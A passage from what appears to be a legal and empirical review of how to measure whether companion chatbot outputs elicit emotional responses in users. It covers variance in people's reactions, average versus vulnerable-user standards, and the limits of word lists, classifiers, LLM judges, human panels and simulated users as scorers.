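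*X* = *M* + (*S* − *M*) + (*P* − *M*) + *I* + *E*

*M* is the average of all the ratings, *S* is the output's average across people, *P* is the person's average across outputs, *I* is the interaction and *E* is the error. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (2016) gives the formula for the interaction. If *C* is the person's usual rating of that output, then *I* = *C* − *P* − *S* + *M*. The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

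Var(*X*) = Var(*S*) + Var(*P*) + Var(*I*) + Var(*E*)

Suppose an AI has only three users and three outputs, and each user rates how strongly they react to each output twice, from 0 to 10.

| | Cancellation notice | Condolence | Joke | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5, 5 | 9, 7 | 5, 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 8, 6 | 3, 3 | 3, 1 | 4 |
| Carla | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 2 |
| Output's average | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

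Anna's two ratings of the condolence average 8, so her interaction with it is 8 − 6 − 4 + 4 = 2. She reacts two points more strongly than expected from her general sensitivity and the condolence's general effect, perhaps because her mother has died. The squared distances of all 18 ratings from the overall average of 4 add up to 100. Differences between people account for 48 of that, interactions for 32, error for 8 and differences between outputs for only 12. The single-rater ICC estimates this last share, 12 per cent of the variation.

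Subtracting each user's neutral baseline would reduce the 48 but would not remove the interaction. In most studies, researchers cannot separate the interaction from error because they collect only one rating.

### How much belongs to the stimulus

Hu and Collier (2025), in *iNews*, asked 291 people in Britain how Facebook news posts made them feel. Each rated about 50 of the 2,899 posts. The post alone accounted for 13.1 per cent of the variation in arousal, and the post and the reader together for 31.7 per cent. The other 68 per cent was a mixture of error and interaction between post and reader.

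*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* brings together similar breakdowns for anxiety and social support. In 22 samples, people said how anxious they would be in situations such as getting a police summons or giving a speech. In two therapy groups, members rated how anxious the other members made them. A meta-analysis covered people's views of how supportive their relatives, teachers, coaches and others were.

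| What people responded to | Response | Stimulus alone | Person | Interaction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News posts | Arousal | 13% | About 19% | Not separated | 68%, including interaction |
| Imagined situations | Anxiety | 7% | 8% | 17% | 68% |
| Members of a therapy group | Anxiety | 3% | 15% | 37% | 45% |
| People who might give support | How supportive they seem | 7% | 27% | 62% | 4% |

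The last row is the most suggestive for companion chatbots, because whether a person seems supportive depends mostly on who is judging. If users judge chatbots the same way, testers will disagree widely about whether a chatbot's condolences are comforting. But the judgements were of people rather than machines, and seeing someone as supportive is not the same as feeling an emotion.

Photographs account for more of the response. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (2019), Brielmann and Pelli asked 757 people how intensely they felt beauty from photographs. Which photograph people saw accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in their answers. In a follow-up, 59 people rated photographs twice. Brielmann and Pelli attributed 19 per cent of the variation to shared taste, 58 per cent to stable personal taste and 23 per cent to unrepeatable variation.

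Those figures probably understate how much people share, because they come from squared correlations. If two people's ratings each combine a shared part with a private part, the correlation between them already equals the shared fraction and doesn't need squaring. Without squaring, the shares are roughly 40, 48 and 12 per cent, with personal taste still the largest, but not by much. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* similarly separated private from shared taste. For lullabies, private taste accounted for 61 per cent of the stable variation in how much listeners liked the singing.

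Results for reading are less encouraging. In *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 81 adults read literary excerpts in Chinese, each divided into seven parts, and rated valence and arousal after every part. A typical reader's ratings correlated with the average of the other readers at 0.52 for valence and 0.27 for arousal. Each excerpt had about 11 readers, and the typical reliability of their average was 0.53 for valence and 0.26 for arousal, which converts to roughly 0.09 and 0.03 for one reader. The part of the story someone had just read therefore explained very little of the arousal they reported.

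Bodily measures can also vary between people. Coan, Allen and McKnight (2002), in *The Generalizability of Trait and State-Manipulated Frontal EEG Asymmetry*, measured the difference in electrical activity between the left and right front of the brain while manipulating people's emotions. The emotional state, the person's stable tendency and the interaction between them each explained about 10 per cent of the variation in this difference.

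For intensity, the text accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in the Chinese stories, 6 per cent in the talk excerpts described earlier and 13 per cent in the news posts. Chatbot replies probably fall in that range. Replies can have a large effect even if their share of the variation is low. If every reply moved every user by five points, the replies' share would be zero, because they would not differ in their effect. Measuring the size of the reaction requires a comparison with the neutral baseline.

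### Film clips and social support

*A robust multivariate structure of interindividual covariation* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2022) measured how much people's reactions to the same stimulus differ. The researchers showed 86 Korean students 144 silent film clips, each 15 seconds long, and asked for valence and arousal ratings on a nine-point scale. Across clips, the standard deviation of the ratings ranged from 0.63 to 1.88 for valence and from 1.10 to 2.02 for arousal. If a clip averages 5 for arousal with a standard deviation of 2, about a third of viewers will rate it below 3 or above 7.

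Kim and colleagues compared each student's ratings with the average of the others. When the average arousal rating rose by one point from one clip to another, some students' ratings rose by about 1.3 points and others' by only 0.7. To explain such differences, they used 67 measures of personality, social life and mental health, and looked for the combination that best matched a combination of response measures. They excluded six students with high depression or anxiety scores from this analysis.

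In the one pattern that held up, students with more social support, higher self-esteem and less loneliness gave more polarised arousal ratings, higher for exciting clips and lower for calm ones. So did students who had been through more bad life events. The correlation between the combination of student characteristics and the combination of ratings was between 0.69 and 0.85, depending on the settings, but this method selects the combinations that correlate most strongly, and with 80 students it will overstate the link. Kim and colleagues also considered whether these students simply preferred the ends of any scale.

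The loneliness result seems to conflict with a common assumption behind companion-chatbot laws, that lonely people react most strongly. But the result is about reactions to silent film clips, and a lonely student may feel little during a car chase yet a great deal when a chatbot asks how her day was.

### Personality and textual events

In *Persona-E²*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how personality relates to emotional reactions to text. They gave personality questionnaires to 36 university-educated people aged 18 to 25, then asked each of them, "How would you feel when reading this event?" for 3,111 events from news, social media and everyday life. The possible answers were anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. They chose the events from 76,773 candidates with the help of a language model's scores, which gave the most weight to predicted differences in reaction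 between personalities. These readers may therefore have disagreed more than they would over ordinary text.

Yang and colleagues sorted the readers by personality into six groups and found that people agreed more within their group than with outsiders. The gap tracked group size almost exactly, shrinking from 26 percentage points for the group of three to 20 for the group of four, 18 for the group of five and 8 for the group of eleven. When they sorted the same people into four groups instead, the groups of four, five and eleven again had gaps of 20, 18 and 8 points, and a group of sixteen had a gap of 6.

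Chance would tend to produce this pattern, because in a group of three each person's answer strongly affects the group's most common answer, so the members will seem to agree. Yang and colleagues equalised the sample sizes in their comparison, which should have removed this effect, but the pattern suggests that it did not remove it completely. Personality may well shape these reactions, but the gaps are weak evidence of how much.

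Language models did not predict the reactions well either. On events where every personality group had a fairly clear reaction, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, chose the right emotion 29 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing among seven answers. It was right 27 per cent of the time when given the readers' personality scores, and 31 per cent when also told to reason step by step. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 100 events, which is too few for a two-point difference to be meaningful. When the model was allowed two guesses, its accuracy was 49 per cent without the personality scores and 56 per cent with them.

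Hu and Collier tested models on a similar task, predicting one reader's arousal rating on a seven-point scale. The models predicted the exact rating around 40 per cent of the time, and accuracy reached 44.4 per cent when the model had seen 32 of that reader's earlier ratings. Newer models may do better at both tasks. But a reader's ratings would vary somewhat if she rated the same text again, and no model can predict that variation.

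### Mood, sex, culture and age

Hu and Collier recorded 47 variables for each reader, including age, gender, politics, trust in news outlets, personality and emotional reactivity. Together these explained 15.2 per cent of the variation in arousal, slightly more than the posts did. With 47 variables and only 291 readers, some of that 15.2 per cent must be due to chance.

Single characteristics have smaller effects. In Brielmann and Pelli's experiment, a person's current mood correlated at 0.20 with their average beauty rating. For the more beautiful photographs the correlation was 0.27, which means that mood accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation between people's averages. This may overstate the effect of mood, because people were asked about it after seeing the photographs, which could have cheered them up. A general capacity for pleasure mattered a little more, with correlations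 of 0.34 to 0.36 for the more beautiful photographs. Depression scores made almost no difference (−0.05).

Men's and women's average ratings of the photographs correlated at 0.94. Most of the disagreement was over photographs of nude couples. Women rated 12 of the 14 more than a point higher than men did. Testing only for an overall difference between the sexes would have missed this, and could also miss a difference in how men and women react to a chatbot's flirtatious replies.

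The evidence on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which neurotic people's reactions were further from the average and less consistent. But *Personality and Augmenting/Reducing (A/R) in auditory event-related potentials (ERPs)* found that related traits, which describe sensitivity to reward and threat, did not significantly predict how people rated emotional pictures. A low rating from someone with alexithymia may mean that she felt little or that she could not tell what she felt, and researchers cannot tell which from the rating alone.

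People can also differ over what calms them. In *Timeless*, Postzich, Blask and colleagues (2016) had 302 students rate pictures from −100 (calm) to +100 (activated). The pleasant pictures that the researchers had chosen as calming averaged −25, but the students' individual averages had a standard deviation of 31. If those averages follow a bell curve, about one student in five found the calming pictures slightly activating.

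Culture seems to matter more for the choice of material than for people's broad reactions. Postzich and colleagues mention that researchers have validated the IAPS photographs in Bosnia and Chile. But *Building bridges to emotion* describes a set of film clips made specifically for Iranian viewers. The clips produced clearly different emotions, and the type of clip accounted for a large part of the pattern in viewers' reports (an effect size of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1). The study shows that local material works, but it doesn't show how much worse foreign material would have done.

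Age matters most for these laws because many of their duties concern minors, but it also has the least evidence. In *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model*, Valkenburg and Peter (2013) argue that people's susceptibility to media depends on their disposition, stage of development and social surroundings. If so, a 13-year-old might react differently from an adult with the same personality. The theory explains why effects differ but doesn't estimate how much more a teenager reacts.

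*Tearjerkers may leave some eyes dry* is well designed to find age differences because it compares how strongly age groups from adolescence to old age feel the intended emotion in each film clip. Reactions also seem to vary more from one child or young teenager to another than from one film clip to another, and traits such as empathy and sensation seeking have not explained why. But the studies by Kim, Yang, Su, and Brielmann and Pelli tested only adults, none of whom was talking to a chatbot. A court that applied their figures to a 13-year-old with a companion app would have to assume that neither age nor the use of a chatbot matters.

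### Two outputs with the same average

These differences create a legal problem when a maker reports an average. In a hypothetical test, 100 users rate their feelings from 0 to 10 before and after one of two messages. "Welcome back" moves every user's rating by 0.4 points. "I'll be lonely when you go" moves five users' ratings by 8 points and has no effect on the other 95. The average change is 0.4 points for both messages.

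| | "Welcome back" | "I'll be lonely when you go" |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Users who change by at least 0.3 points | 100% | 5% |
| Users who change by at least 1 point | 0% | 5% |
| Users who change by at least 5 points | 0% | 5% |

An experiment that compared only group averages would find the same effect for both messages. If users' ratings normally have a standard deviation of 2, both effects are only 0.2 standard deviations. The spread of the ratings could reveal the difference. "Welcome back" would leave the standard deviation at 2, while the message about loneliness would raise it to about 2.7, provided the five sensitive users started out no different from the rest. Makers should therefore publish the spread along with the average. They should also test more than 20 people, because a panel of that size would include none of the sensitive users more than a third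 of the time.

### Average, reasonable or vulnerable

Whether the message about loneliness is "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user" depends on which user the court has in mind.

An average-user standard is the easiest to measure. A maker can estimate the average reaction before release, and it won't lose the exemption because of one unusually sensitive customer. If "average" means the median user, the standard also fits the reading of "likely" as more than half. But the median user feels nothing in response to the message about loneliness, and feigned loneliness is one of the tactics that Washington forbids with minors. The standard would therefore exempt a device because most people are unaffected by a tactic that worried the legislature.

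A reasonable-user standard is familiar, since SB 243's duty to disclose already uses one, but it is difficult to apply because so much of the variation between people is stable and personal. Anna, who is moved by the condolence, and Carla, who is not, are both reasonable. The standard works better if the court asks whether a reaction is understandable in someone with the user's history. Anna's grief then counts, and so might the distress of a lonely user whose speaker says it will miss her. This version relies more on judgement than on measurement, so it gives a maker less certainty before release.

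A vulnerable-user standard best fits the purposes written into Washington's act. It also fits the words "the user", because the user may be one of the five. One objection is that almost any sentence will upset somebody, so no device would ever be exempt. Another difficulty is that when interactions are large, no fixed class of people is vulnerable to everything. In the first table, Anna reacts most to the condolence, but Ben reacts most to the cancellation notice. A panel of people chosen for their general sensitivity could leave him out.

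This standard would be workable under the rule suggested earlier for the calendar reminder, which chooses the population based on the information the system had. The maker could estimate separate elicitation rates for children and for users who have mentioned a death. This would not protect people whose vulnerability the system could not detect. Estimating the rate for children would also require parents to consent to tests meant to upset their children.

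## Scoring the emotional intensity of single AI outputs

Tests on children or bereaved users are slow and ethically awkward, and a chatbot can produce new text far faster than its maker can recruit people to test it on. Researchers therefore mostly score the text itself, often by machine. These scores can be fairly consistent, but nearly all measure the emotion a text expresses or the emotion readers perceive in it, rather than the emotion it elicits.

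The emotion a message expresses can differ from the emotion it elicits. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient, "The biopsy shows cancer," and a companion app tells a user who has passed her driving test, "I'm SO thrilled for you!!!" The first message expresses no emotion but may deeply distress the patient, while the user may barely notice the second, even though it is full of emotion.

### From prompts to a score

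To measure the emotional intensity of a system's outputs, researchers have to choose prompts, collect the replies, score them, check the scores against people's judgements, and combine them into a figure for the whole system. Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) took all these steps in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* to test steering, which means changing a language model's internal activations while it writes so that the text becomes, for example, more joyful. They prepared 1,280 short scenarios, 160 for each of eight emotions, and kept half for evaluation. Each model answered every scenario five times because its replies vary from run to run. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the target emotion, and the researchers averaged the scores.

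The score can depend largely on the choice of prompts. Yong and colleagues chose scenarios that suited a particular emotion, and their published example, a quarrel about money, ends with the question "how do you feel inside?" One small model averaged about 70 out of 100 on such scenarios without any steering. These scenarios are fine for testing steering, but the same model would presumably score far lower on recipes and train times. The maker of a smart speaker would need prompts sampled from real use, because testing mostly weather questions could produce a flatteringly low score.

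Averaging scores across replies can hide one emotionally intense reply, just as averaging across users can hide a few sensitive ones. If four replies to a prompt score 10 and the fifth scores 90, the average is 26. Reporting the share of replies above a certain score would show the fifth.

### Word lists

The simplest scorer looks up each word in a list of rated words, such as ANEW, and averages the ratings. It can detect that "The biopsy shows cancer" is unpleasant, because any list that includes "cancer" will rate that word as very unpleasant. But it would give "The biopsy shows no cancer" almost the same score. In a congratulatory message with capitals and exclamation marks, it would count the word "thrilled" but not the capitals or punctuation.

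Su and colleagues had readers rate their feelings after each part of a Chinese literary excerpt. They also scored the excerpts with a list of 5,465 Chinese words and phrases, which covered 98 per cent of the parts. But within a typical excerpt, the list's scores correlated with the readers' average ratings at only 0.26 for valence and 0.25 for arousal.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a program trained on texts that people have labelled with emotions. It usually gives a probability for each emotion. Researchers often treat this probability as the emotion's intensity, but the two are different quantities. For example, "I'm quite pleased" almost certainly expresses joy, but the joy is mild.

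In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2025) steered a model towards six emotions at increasing strengths, then compared a classifier's scores for the resulting texts with ratings from 190 people. The correlation between the scores and the ratings averaged 0.78, ranging from 0.16 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust. But each correlation uses only eight pairs of averages, one for each steering strength. The correlations therefore show that the classifier mostly followed the general rise in emotion, not that it could score a single output.

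The classifier also made errors that a high correlation can hide. At the strongest steering, its scores for disgust and fear came close to the maximum of 1, while people's average ratings stayed below 5 out of 7. When Diallo and colleagues steered the text towards anger, people's anger ratings rose from 0.9 to 3.1, but the classifier's anger score reached only about 0.2 and its disgust score passed 0.5. People also noticed some disgust, but they could rate both emotions highly, whereas the classifier's probabilities had to add up to 1.

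A classifier would almost certainly label the congratulation as joy. Its score for the biopsy result is harder to guess, because it depends on whether the people who labelled the training texts treated plainly worded bad news as sad or as neutral.

### A rubric for an LLM judge

An LLM judge, a language model instructed to score outputs against a rubric, is more flexible, because the researcher can simply describe what to look for. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, published a full rubric for emotional intensity. They were studying how texts change as AI systems pass them along, and found that emotional posts became much flatter. Their judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The rubric, slightly shortened, was:

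| Score | Emotional expression | What the judge should look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Purely factual, neutral tone |
| 2 | Minimal | Slight hints of feeling |
| 3 | Mild | Some emotional language, but restrained |
| 4 | Moderate | Clear emotions in a balanced delivery |
| 5 | Strong | Emphatic and clearly emotional |
| 6 | Very strong | Highly emphatic, intense language |
| 7 | Extremely intense | Overwhelming emotion, hyperbole, capitals, exclamation marks |

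Every level of the rubric describes the wording, so a judge that follows it should give "The biopsy shows cancer" a 1 and the congratulation at least a 5. Those scores would be correct as measures of emotional expression, which Ghafouri and Ferrara wanted to study. It would be a mistake to use them to decide which message is likely to elicit an emotional response.

Other rubrics would give the same result. Yong and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o give "The report shows the results" as an example of a reply that should score 0, and the biopsy message has almost the same form. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) instructs its judge to "Focus on tone/attitude, not content valence", which would exclude the fact that cancer is bad news. But the same study also asked a language model to write sentences that convey emotion through events alone, such as a manager telling someone to redo a report.

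Ghafouri and Ferrara checked their judge on five versions of a post about moving to Seattle for a new job, ranging from a flat announcement to one that begins "I'M SHAKING." The judge scored each version 20 times, and the averages rose in the intended order, from 1.8 to 5.95. But the scores for the most intense post had a standard deviation of 2.11. On a scale that ends at 7, that much variation around an average of 5.95 means at least one score was a 1. When the judge scored all five posts together, the same post averaged 6.95 and its scores hardly varied, so a text's score can depend on which other texts are scored with it.

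That check compared the judge's scores with the researchers' intentions, not with readers' reactions. In a separate experiment, people read the flattest and the most intense of the five posts and rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7. The average for "I feel connected to the person who wrote this" was 3.22 for the flat post and 4.01 for the intense one. For "This post will stick with me", the averages were 2.86 and 3.98. The readers' answers differed by about one point between the two posts, while the judge's scores differed by more than four. However, a point on the readers' scales is not equivalent to a point on the judge's scale, and feeling connected is only one kind of response.

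### Checking judges against people

Yong and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with people. Two graduate-level annotators used GPT-4o's rubric to score a sample of replies, apparently ten for each emotion. The annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.83 on average, and GPT-4o's scores correlated with the annotators' average at 0.75. Agreement was highest for surprise, at 0.89, and lowest for sadness, at 0.57. With only ten replies, a measured correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to about 0.88.

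This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o can apply the rubric much as people do. It is not evidence about anyone's feelings, because the annotators, like GPT-4o, were scoring expression. GPT-4o's scores also correlated at 0.77 with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yong and colleagues take this as further support for using GPT-4o as a judge, but two models using the same rubric can miss the same things.

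A high correlation does not show that scores are at the right level either. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) used an LLM judge for a different task, scoring how far models endorsed people's premature decisions. Two human coders and the judge ranked 72 replies fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but the coders' scores were about 24 points higher. The researchers therefore analysed ranks. A regulator with a fixed cut-off could not do this. If the cut-off were 50, a reply that the judge scored 40 would fall below it, but people might score the same reply 64.

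A judge's scores also can't separate better outputs from worse ones when nearly all of them get the top score. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of empathetic medical conversations in Japanese, a Google model gave one system's dialogues at least 4.97 out of 5 on all seven criteria. Crowd workers scored those dialogues lower, and their scores correlated moderately or strongly with the judge's for most of the other systems but not for this one.

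Testing several candidate judges before choosing one is a sensible precaution. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes such a test, which compared several leading models with 405 labels that three psychological experts gave to answers to 75 questions. For elicited emotion, the labels would have to come from users, because an expert can assess a reply but can't report what its recipient felt.

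### Asking a model to predict feelings

The obvious remedy is to ask the model how the recipient would feel. If asked this, a current model would easily predict that a cancer diagnosis upsets people. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) took a step in this direction by telling models to rate sentences by "how the text makes you feel as a reader". For the purposes of the chatbot laws, the model's answer is a prediction about people, so it needs checking against what people report.

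Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, asked five models to rate words (including the ANEW words) and photographs that large groups of people had already rated. Each model did the ratings 20 times. Across models and materials, the correlations with people's average ratings were 0.86 to 0.91 for happiness but only 0.59 to 0.81 for arousal, the lowest of any scale. All these correlations may be inflated, since the human ratings had been public for years and could have been in the models' training data.

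A model's 20 sets of ratings also varied less than people's ratings did, which matters because the elicitation rate counts individuals. Suppose people's ratings of a message follow a bell curve, with an average of 5 on a nine-point scale and a standard deviation of 2. About 16 per cent of people would then rate it above 7. A model whose repeated ratings also average 5, but with a standard deviation of 0.5, would put almost nobody above 7, so it would greatly underestimate how many people react strongly. The title of the 2026 study on emotion labels suggests the same weakness.

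Su and colleagues ran the most careful test of model ratings against what readers felt. Three 2026 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, received the literary excerpts one part at a time, as the 81 readers had, and rated each part before seeing the next. Within a typical excerpt, GPT-5.6-sol's ratings correlated with the readers' averages at 0.73 for valence and 0.61 for arousal. The model was closer to the average than a typical reader was. This is not very surprising, because each reader's ratings also include personal reactions that averaging removes.

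Some of that success did not require understanding the text. Arousal tends to build as a story goes on, so a formula that used only each part's position and readers' ratings at the same position in the other 38 excerpts reached a correlation of 0.47 for arousal. Su and colleagues therefore estimated the valence and arousal ratings that position and vocabulary together would predict, and subtracted them from the readers' actual ratings. They then tested whether a model's ratings of an excerpt matched the remainder for that excerpt better than the remainders for the other 38. The correct excerpt was the best match between 8 and 21 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent by chance. The models' ratings therefore reflected something specific to each text, but not enough to identify it reliably.

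The models did worse at predicting the ratings' actual values. On a nine-point scale, GPT-5.6-sol typically missed the readers' average by 1.29 points for valence and 1.04 for arousal. The formula based on position and vocabulary missed by only 0.71 and 0.49, because Su and colleagues had fitted it to other human ratings, which put its predictions in roughly the part of the scale that readers used. A maker could probably correct an LLM judge in the same way, but would first need real recipients to rate what they felt.

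### What human panels can tell

People can score outputs too, but the usefulness of their ratings depends on the question they are asked. Diallo and colleagues collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 participants of the emotion they would assign to a text. The researchers deliberately asked them to rate what the text conveyed, not what they felt. A panel with those instructions might well give the biopsy message a low score. Even with these instructions, agreement was modest, with single-rater reliability ranging from 0.24 to 0.43 for five of the emotions and only 0.05 for surprise.

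Diallo and colleagues also screened out people who misjudged the main emotion in more than two of five practice texts. This screening makes sense for perceived emotion, where an answer can be wrong. It would be a mistake in a test of elicitation, because people who misidentify the emotion in a text still have feelings about it.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well outsiders can identify what people feel from what they write. The 123 writers of 729 social media posts labelled the emotions in their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people and five language models then tried to identify the writers' emotions. Agreement with the writers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 (chance level) to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

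The models did somewhat better than the people, mainly because they found more of the authors' emotions. They identified 50 per cent of the authors' labels on average, while annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the author identified 29 per cent. Only 38 per cent of the guesses were right for both the models and these annotators. Annotators with different backgrounds did slightly worse than those who resembled the author.

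The people who wrote the posts selected the emotions they believed their posts expressed, so even this did not purely measure what they felt. Choosing among 28 labels is also harder than deciding whether someone had any emotional response. But the outsiders could read what the person wrote, while someone scoring a chatbot's output before release can read only what the person will receive.

### Support that seems empathic

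The experiments closest to companion chatbots are about empathy. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Three language models wrote some of the replies, and people with a background in psychology wrote the others. Independent raters gave the models' replies average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human replies, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite a review in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI.

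They also found a likely reason. Most of the AI replies followed a template that paraphrased the person's problem and validated their feelings, then gave advice or information. Longer versions of the template fitted 83 to 90 per cent of the models' replies. If people like the formula, a model can get a high empathy score every time by following it. But ratings from people who see each reply once can't show whether the formula becomes less effective with daily use.

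*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) separates different kinds of perceived empathy. In the first of two experiments, 641 people read advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4. On a five-point scale, the AI advice scored higher for seeming to detect the friend's emotional state (4.08 against 3.56) and for seeming motivated to engage with her (4.23 against 3.92). Scores for whether the author seemed to share similar emotions did not differ reliably.

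All three questions are about the author, so a reader can agree that the author seems to understand the friend without feeling anything herself. Perceived empathy may well contribute to an emotional response when the reader is the person in distress, but the raters in both studies were bystanders.

In two earlier experiments that Festor and colleagues describe, the recipients themselves rated the replies. In a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, people described a difficult situation of their own, received a reply from Microsoft's Bing Chat or from a person, and rated how heard it made them feel. AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones did when people believed that a human had written them. In a 2025 study by Rubin and others, people shared an emotional experience in a chat window and found the reply less empathic if they thought it came from an AI. Festor and colleagues found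 little effect of this kind in their own data.

If the label does matter, the same words can affect readers differently depending on who they think wrote them, and a scorer given only the text can't capture this. Washington requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial, so ratings from people who think a human wrote the message poorly predict how the chatbot's users will respond.

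### A valid test of elicitation

A valid test would give the output to its intended audience during a realistic exchange, ask them what they felt, and compare their answers with responses to a neutral message. The companion app could test its congratulation in the way suggested earlier for the speaker's condolence, with "I've noted that you passed" as the plain acknowledgement. Users would know they were talking to a machine and would need to agree beforehand to take part.

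The hospital can't run the same test, because nobody may give patients false diagnoses at random. It could compare two wordings of a true diagnosis, but that would measure only the effect of the wording. To measure the effect of the news itself, it would have to ask patients how they felt before and after, or compare patients who received good results with those who received bad ones, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

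A maker could then use these results to adjust a cheaper scorer, such as an LLM judge. If 100 recipients rated each of 50 outputs, and another 100 rated a neutral message in each of the same contexts, the maker would have 10,000 ratings. It could use some of the outputs to adjust the judge and the rest to check whether the judge accurately predicts the share of people who respond to each output, as well as how the outputs rank.

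The table compares the closest existing studies with this standard.

| Study | Felt response | Neutral baseline | Intended recipients | Realistic context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diallo and colleagues | No, emotion conveyed by the text | Unsteered text, not necessarily neutral | No | No |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara (reader experiment) | Partly, such as feeling connected | Yes, a flat version of the post | No, strangers to the author | No |
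| Su and colleagues | Yes | No | Students, not chatbot users | No, literary excerpts in class |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | No, perceived empathy | No, human-written replies | No, independent raters | Partly, replies to real posts |
| Yin, Jia and Wakslak | Partly, feeling heard | No, human-written replies | Yes | Partly, a reply to their own problem |

None of them meets all four requirements. Yin, Jia and Wakslak's design needs the fewest changes. It would test whether the reply elicits emotion if researchers added a group that receives a plain acknowledgement and asked people about their mood before and after the reply.

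## Measuring emotional effects across conversations and in real use

Even a perfect test of one reply would miss much of a companion app's effect on someone who talks to it every evening. That user reads thousands of replies, and each one follows on from what the user and the app have already said.

Memory can make a message more moving than its words alone would be. Suppose a smart speaker with memory switched on asks its owner, two weeks after she mentioned her mother's death, "How was the funeral?" The words express almost no emotion, but she could be moved a good deal that the device remembered. Chatbots also tend to match the mood of their users' messages, so the same app writes sad replies to sad people and cheerful replies to cheerful ones. Small effects can add up over weeks. Users also choose the topics. A man who opens the app to talk about his break-up is already upset, so both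 sides of the conversation will look emotional even if the chatbot has little effect on how he feels.

### Reactions, attachment, reliance and harm

Studies that follow people for weeks mostly measure attachment, reliance or harm rather than reactions to a single message. Attachment is a lasting bond, such as fondness for the app and distress at losing it. Reliance is a habit of turning to the chatbot for support, sometimes instead of other people. Harm is a lasting change for the worse, such as growing lonelier or seeing friends less.

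The statutory phrase clearly covers a momentary reaction. It probably covers attachment too, because fondness is an emotion and the phrase uses the plural "outputs", so a bond formed over many replies could be a response to all of them. Reliance fits less well because it is a pattern of behaviour, and someone can consult a chatbot about every decision without feeling much when it answers. Reliance is better evidence that a device sustains a relationship, which is the other half of the device clause. The phrase doesn't require harm, so a maker can't keep its exemption by showing that no user became lonelier.

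### How closely chatbots follow their users' moods

For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues collected 39,554 screenshots of chats that users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. An AI model transcribed the images and marked who wrote each message, with about 90 per cent accuracy in a check of 200 screenshots. A classifier trained on the *GoEmotions* comments then scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions.

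Chu and colleagues compared the emotions in each user message with those in the chatbot's reply using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two messages have the same mix of emotions and 0 if they have none in common. The average was 0.46, significantly above zero. That is an easy test to pass, because the scores can't be negative and two unrelated cheerful messages would also score above zero. A more demanding test compared how emotions rose and fell in real conversations and in randomly paired ones. The two sides matched more closely in the real conversations.

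The chatbots' replies reflected some of the users' emotions more than others. When a user's message scored 0.3 higher for joy, the reply scored about 0.1 higher, a slope of 0.33. The slope was 0.31 for love but only 0.11 for anger and 0.07 for surprise. On average, the chatbots also expressed more joy and optimism than their users, and less anger and disgust.

All of this is expressed emotion, and it mostly shows how users affect chatbots, whereas the statutes are about how chatbots affect users. For seven of the eight emotions, the user was usually the first to score above 0.5. A log study of elicitation would start from the chatbot's reply and look at the user's next message, though that is still only indirect evidence of what the user felt. The screenshots average only between five and six messages, so earlier messages that aren't shown may have influenced the emotions in them. People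 also tend to post their strangest or most dramatic exchanges.

### Simulated users

A developer can test longer conversations without recruiting anyone by using a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with a particular history and worries. The simulated user talks with the chatbot and, unlike a fixed script, can react to what the chatbot writes. An LLM judge then scores the transcript.

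*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a user simulator trained partly on user messages from tens of thousands of real conversations. The simulator plays 500 characters, each with things to reveal at three depths. One woman who is about to marry will readily explain how she chose her fiancé, but the chatbot must earn her trust before she will admit that she fears losing control of her life. If it tells her that she is overthinking, she withdraws. The chatbot being tested can't see these rules. Each of 28 chatbots had a 20-turn conversation with every character in Chinese and another in English. Three LLM judges from different companies scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on each of ten skills, such as recognising emotion and challenging the user when necessary.

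LLM judges tend to favour models from their own company, by 0.2 to 0.3 points here. An obvious remedy is to exclude each judge from scoring its relatives, but then different chatbots face different judges, some stricter than others. Liu and colleagues instead used an item response model, a method from educational testing that separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Their version separates the quality of a chatbot from the severity of a judge:

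*X*ᵢⱼ = *θ*ᵢ + *β*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

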